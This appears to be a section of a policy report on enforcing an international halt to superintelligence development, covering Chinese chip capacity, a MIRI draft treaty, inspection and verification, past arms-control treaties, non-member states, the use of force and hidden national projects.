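Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI, which estimates chip production partly from memory supplies, expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

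Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. If it then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A coalition that stopped memory smuggling could therefore slow China considerably.

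But a small share of a very large total can still be dangerous. If a developer linked all of Huawei's 2026 chips and ran them at half speed, it could complete a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, ten times the highest proposed cap, in about four and a half months. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

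Huawei already operates one data centre big enough for large training runs, in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 2026) lists about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment there. At half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and 10²⁷ in 144 days.

Horinger has about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. That record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that pace held, the largest site now has roughly fourteen times Horinger's computing power. Another building at Horinger should open around the end of 2026, and the site could reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

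### What the two governments have said

At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. They had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

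Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

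These are small steps towards a halt. Scher and colleagues list a hotline among the measures governments could take immediately, and the new channel is roughly that. But neither government has publicly offered to declare its chips, limit training or admit foreign inspectors. Xi's remark is compatible with a halt, but also with much weaker rules about how people use AI.

The MIRI draft would give China the same veto as the United States, although China has about an eighth of the computing power of the five big American companies. Sales of AI chips between members would also have a presumption of approval, so Chinese companies could buy chips that American export controls now deny them, provided the chips were kept under supervision. AsiaOne reported that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Bessent had seen few Chinese orders for it.

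American opponents would object that China could accumulate Nvidia's best chips and then withdraw. The draft partly answers this with stricter rules for chipmaking machines, which can be sold only if both powers consent, because a factory can produce chips for many years after a country withdraws. The chips themselves would still shorten China's breakout time, so the United States would have to rely more on its inspectors as its technical advantage shrank.

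### Taiwan and American data centres abroad

Taiwan's legal status would complicate an agreement. The MIRI draft sets refusal as the default for any transfer of AI chips or chipmaking machines to a state or territory outside the agreement. If Taiwan were outside it, TSMC could lose access to new machines from ASML, and most of the world's chip production would suffer. If Taiwan joined as a state, China would probably refuse to sign.

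Scher and colleagues want Taiwan to accept the rules without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities. That would avoid the problem of recognizing Taiwan as a state, but Beijing could still stop TSMC from expanding, because every decision on new chipmaking machines would need Chinese consent. The United States could do the same to Chinese factories. Taiwan would have no vote, and the draft does not settle whether Chinese officials could enter its plants. Taiwan might accept American or international inspectors more readily, but China would then have to rely on their counts of the world's most important chip supply.

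American companies present a similar problem because they own chips in many countries. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle among those with foreign sites. The US government can forbid an American company from training a model anywhere in the world, but it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data center without permission. The host government could also seize the chips if it decided to join the race to build advanced AI.

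On 20 November 2026 Trump announced that the United States would not let its companies build data centres in other countries, then said that they could but would face a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials and gave no details of the tax. Trump also said that a proposed data centre in Finland would not go ahead. He wanted to keep jobs and computing power out of Chinese hands, and did not connect the tax with limits on training.

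Keeping more AI chips in the United States would make a halt easier to enforce there, since one government would have authority over more of the chips. But it could make an international agreement harder to reach, because the United States could resume large training runs faster if it broke the agreement, and China would have to rely more on inspections on US territory.

Under the MIRI draft, each member is responsible for every covered cluster on its territory, whoever owns it. The draft's research ban also covers work split between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work done on its territory.

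### How rivals could check on each other

Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, because neither would rely on an international body alone. The agreement's technical body would give both countries everything it received, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Members would also promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites or interfere with the satellites.

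For its Horinger entry, Epoch AI used satellite images to date the opening of individual buildings, in one case to within about two months, without access to the site. A government with its own satellites could take images more often, but it still would not see what the chips were computing.

American and Chinese inspectors stationed on site would both have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it began. Either could refuse or demand changes. This would give each side strong assurance about declared runs, but it would also let each delay the other's legal projects, such as a medical model, during an unrelated dispute.

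For suspicious sites, Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1990s treaty that bans such weapons. It would work as follows:

1. A member presents evidence and asks for an inspection.
2. The governing council, which initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus.
3. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
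4. Inspectors whom both the host and the accuser have approved enter the site and report only what is relevant to the agreement.

The second step is a serious weakness because the council needs consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it. MIRI has elsewhere described inspections that either power could demand, which would work better than the rule in its draft. The convention's stronger rule has hardly been tested, though, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an accusation would fail or that the accused country would request an inspection in return.

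The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Parshall calculated that finding hidden sites at random could take from ten to more than 24,000 visits a year, so foreign inspectors would need good tips and have to leave most of the searching to local authorities.

With a day's notice of an inspection, an owner could not empty a large data centre, which would have more than a thousand tonnes of servers. But the owner could still remove other evidence, including a newly trained model, before inspectors arrived. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter fits on a drive the size of a phone.

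### What earlier treaties achieved

Scher and colleagues cite all the treaties in this table as precedents, but caution that they show only that governments can agree to such rules, not that the rules will work for AI.

| Treaty | How members checked | What it achieved | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Lists of ships and notices of replacements, but no inspections | Naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships | Japan built cruisers above the limit and left at the end of 1936 |
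| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | International inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities | 191 parties, and probably fewer nuclear states than otherwise | Iraq cheated, North Korea left, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspections for 13 years, with monitors at factory gates | The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
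| START I, 1991 | Exchange of site locations, and hundreds of inspections in the first few years | Each side had to retire more than 4,000 warheads | Russia suspended its part in a successor treaty in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Declarations and inspections | Members declared 97 production plants, most of which inspectors have confirmed destroyed | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

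Inspectors did best with large objects that both sides had declared. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and X-ray some of them, which worked because a missile is too big to carry out unnoticed. Inspectors posted at a chip-packaging plant could similarly count boxes, but Scher and colleagues concede that an inspector cannot judge a chip's capabilities from the outside.

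Undeclared work was much harder to find. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors look for material a country has not declared.

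The naval treaty had a different weakness. It tightly capped battleships and aircraft carriers but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed by building cruisers. Chipmakers responded similarly to American export thresholds, by making chips that the thresholds did not cover.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided rules they could not check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries would have had trouble detecting them. That is a reason to start with a training cap near 10²⁷ FLOP, which existing methods could probably enforce at declared sites. MIRI would answer that a cap chosen because it is easy to inspect could be far too high to be safe. Neither point settles where the cap should be, but rivals who cannot verify a cap each have a reason to suspect the other of exceeding it.

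### Countries that stay outside

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes several ways that even a country with no plans to build superintelligence can weaken a halt by staying out. Its companies could undercut competitors that pay for monitoring, and those competitors would lobby their own governments against joining. Researchers could move there, and a member government could use it as a place for secret work. Monitoring countries outside the agreement also costs money, which gives small countries a reason to delay joining until richer members have done most of the work.

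The draft would first offer countries rewards for joining. Members could use supervised computing clusters for approved purposes, and wealthy countries would pay part of the poorer ones' costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could monitor their use, but members could withdraw that access too.

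Denying chips to a country would work well if it had few, since it could hardly build a modern chip industry alone, but slowly if it already had many. The team expects an outsider's stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. If 5 per cent failed each year, it would take more than 13 years for half to fail. Older chips would also lose less of their relative value during a halt, because nobody else could openly train large models on newer ones.

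People are harder to contain than chips. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and could arrest researchers who had broken the ban abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes funding safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent.

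Sanctions would come next. The MIRI team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology, but they are discouraging precedents for a halt. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A nuclear strategy that delays most countries and fails against one can still count as a success, but by MIRI's own reasoning, a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

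Sabotage can delay a training run without open war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. An attack on a data centre might corrupt a training run or damage the cooling system. But Iran replaced its centrifuges and continued enriching uranium, and a developer could restart from a saved copy of the model. A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to disconnect and hide its data centres.

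### The use of force

The MIRI draft permits members to seize chips or attack AI hardware as a last resort, if they have "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or soon will. It calls these steps Protective Actions. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and take no territory. Other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

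The safeguards have gaps because a member may attack first and face a review by the council afterwards, where the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. A country outside the agreement has made no promise to tolerate an attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right covers a threat that has not yet materialised.

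Yudkowsky made the starkest case for force in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He argued that governments should fear a war between countries less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. If a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, a war that left survivors would be less bad. The argument weakens quickly as that certainty falls, because deaths from a war would be much more predictable than deaths from one more training run.

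*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers will deter one another from seeking AI dominance, because a rival that felt threatened could sabotage the attempt. It does not propose a general halt. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres if those failed. To make the threat less dangerous, the paper suggests that governments build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

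The main advantage of relying on rival states to destroy a dangerous AI project is that it needs no treaty. But the rivals must notice the project in time, judge correctly how advanced it is, and destroy it before the developer copies the model elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because each side can recognize a missile launch and retaliate afterward, whereas a state trying to stop an AI project would have to attack before the danger was proven.

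Critics fear that enforcing a halt with military strikes would start the war it was meant to prevent. A strike on a data centre in China would be an attack on a nuclear power, whose government might not believe that the attacker would stop there. Governments also misread evidence, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Evidence about a data centre is even more ambiguous, because the same chips can run hospital software or a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues accept that such attacks are escalatory, but think a halt needs the threat of attack to deter governments that see superintelligence as a prize.

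The attacks on Iran show that force can reach many of a country's facilities but may settle little. Israel bombed many Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Eight months after that, both countries were at war with Iran again.

That second war also reached data centres. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services in the region. They showed that a state with cheap weapons can easily hit a data centre and that ordinary customers suffer as a result, although the attacks had nothing to do with limiting AI.

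### A secret project inside a member country

The hardest case is a government that signs the agreement, declares most of its chips and hides the rest. Such a government controls the police, the electricity company and the inspectors who search its own territory. The MIRI draft would also allow less physical access to military and intelligence sites, which are the obvious places to hide chips.

A hidden training run would not need many chips, and each government would know that the other could attempt one. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Such a cluster would equal 0.7 per cent of what the five largest American companies owned at the end of 2025. China could build one with less than a sixth of the chips that smugglers have probably brought in. Many of those chips do not appear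 under their real owner in any manufacturer's records.

Scher and colleagues reply that a secret programme would have to escape several kinds of detection at once. American and Chinese intelligence agencies already watch each other closely, and would have more reason to do so during a halt. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips through suppliers that kept records. Its staff might also inform on it because they feared the project, and the draft offers asylum to informants and their families. There is a precedent in a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families.

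Scher and colleagues also want governments to act early. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but might appear once governments understood the military value of superintelligence. A secret project that began after chip tracking was in place would have to steal its hardware.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a determined state can keep a very large project mostly secret for well over a decade. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its work until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so a halt with resident officials and chip registers should make cheating easier to detect. But a hidden training run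 might need to stay secret for only months.

MIRI also argues that a leader who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. Cheating would therefore be less likely if both governments were convinced of the danger. It would be more likely if a leader had signed under pressure, or came to think that their own scientists had solved the safety problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a rival's secret project and abandoning the agreement to race against it.
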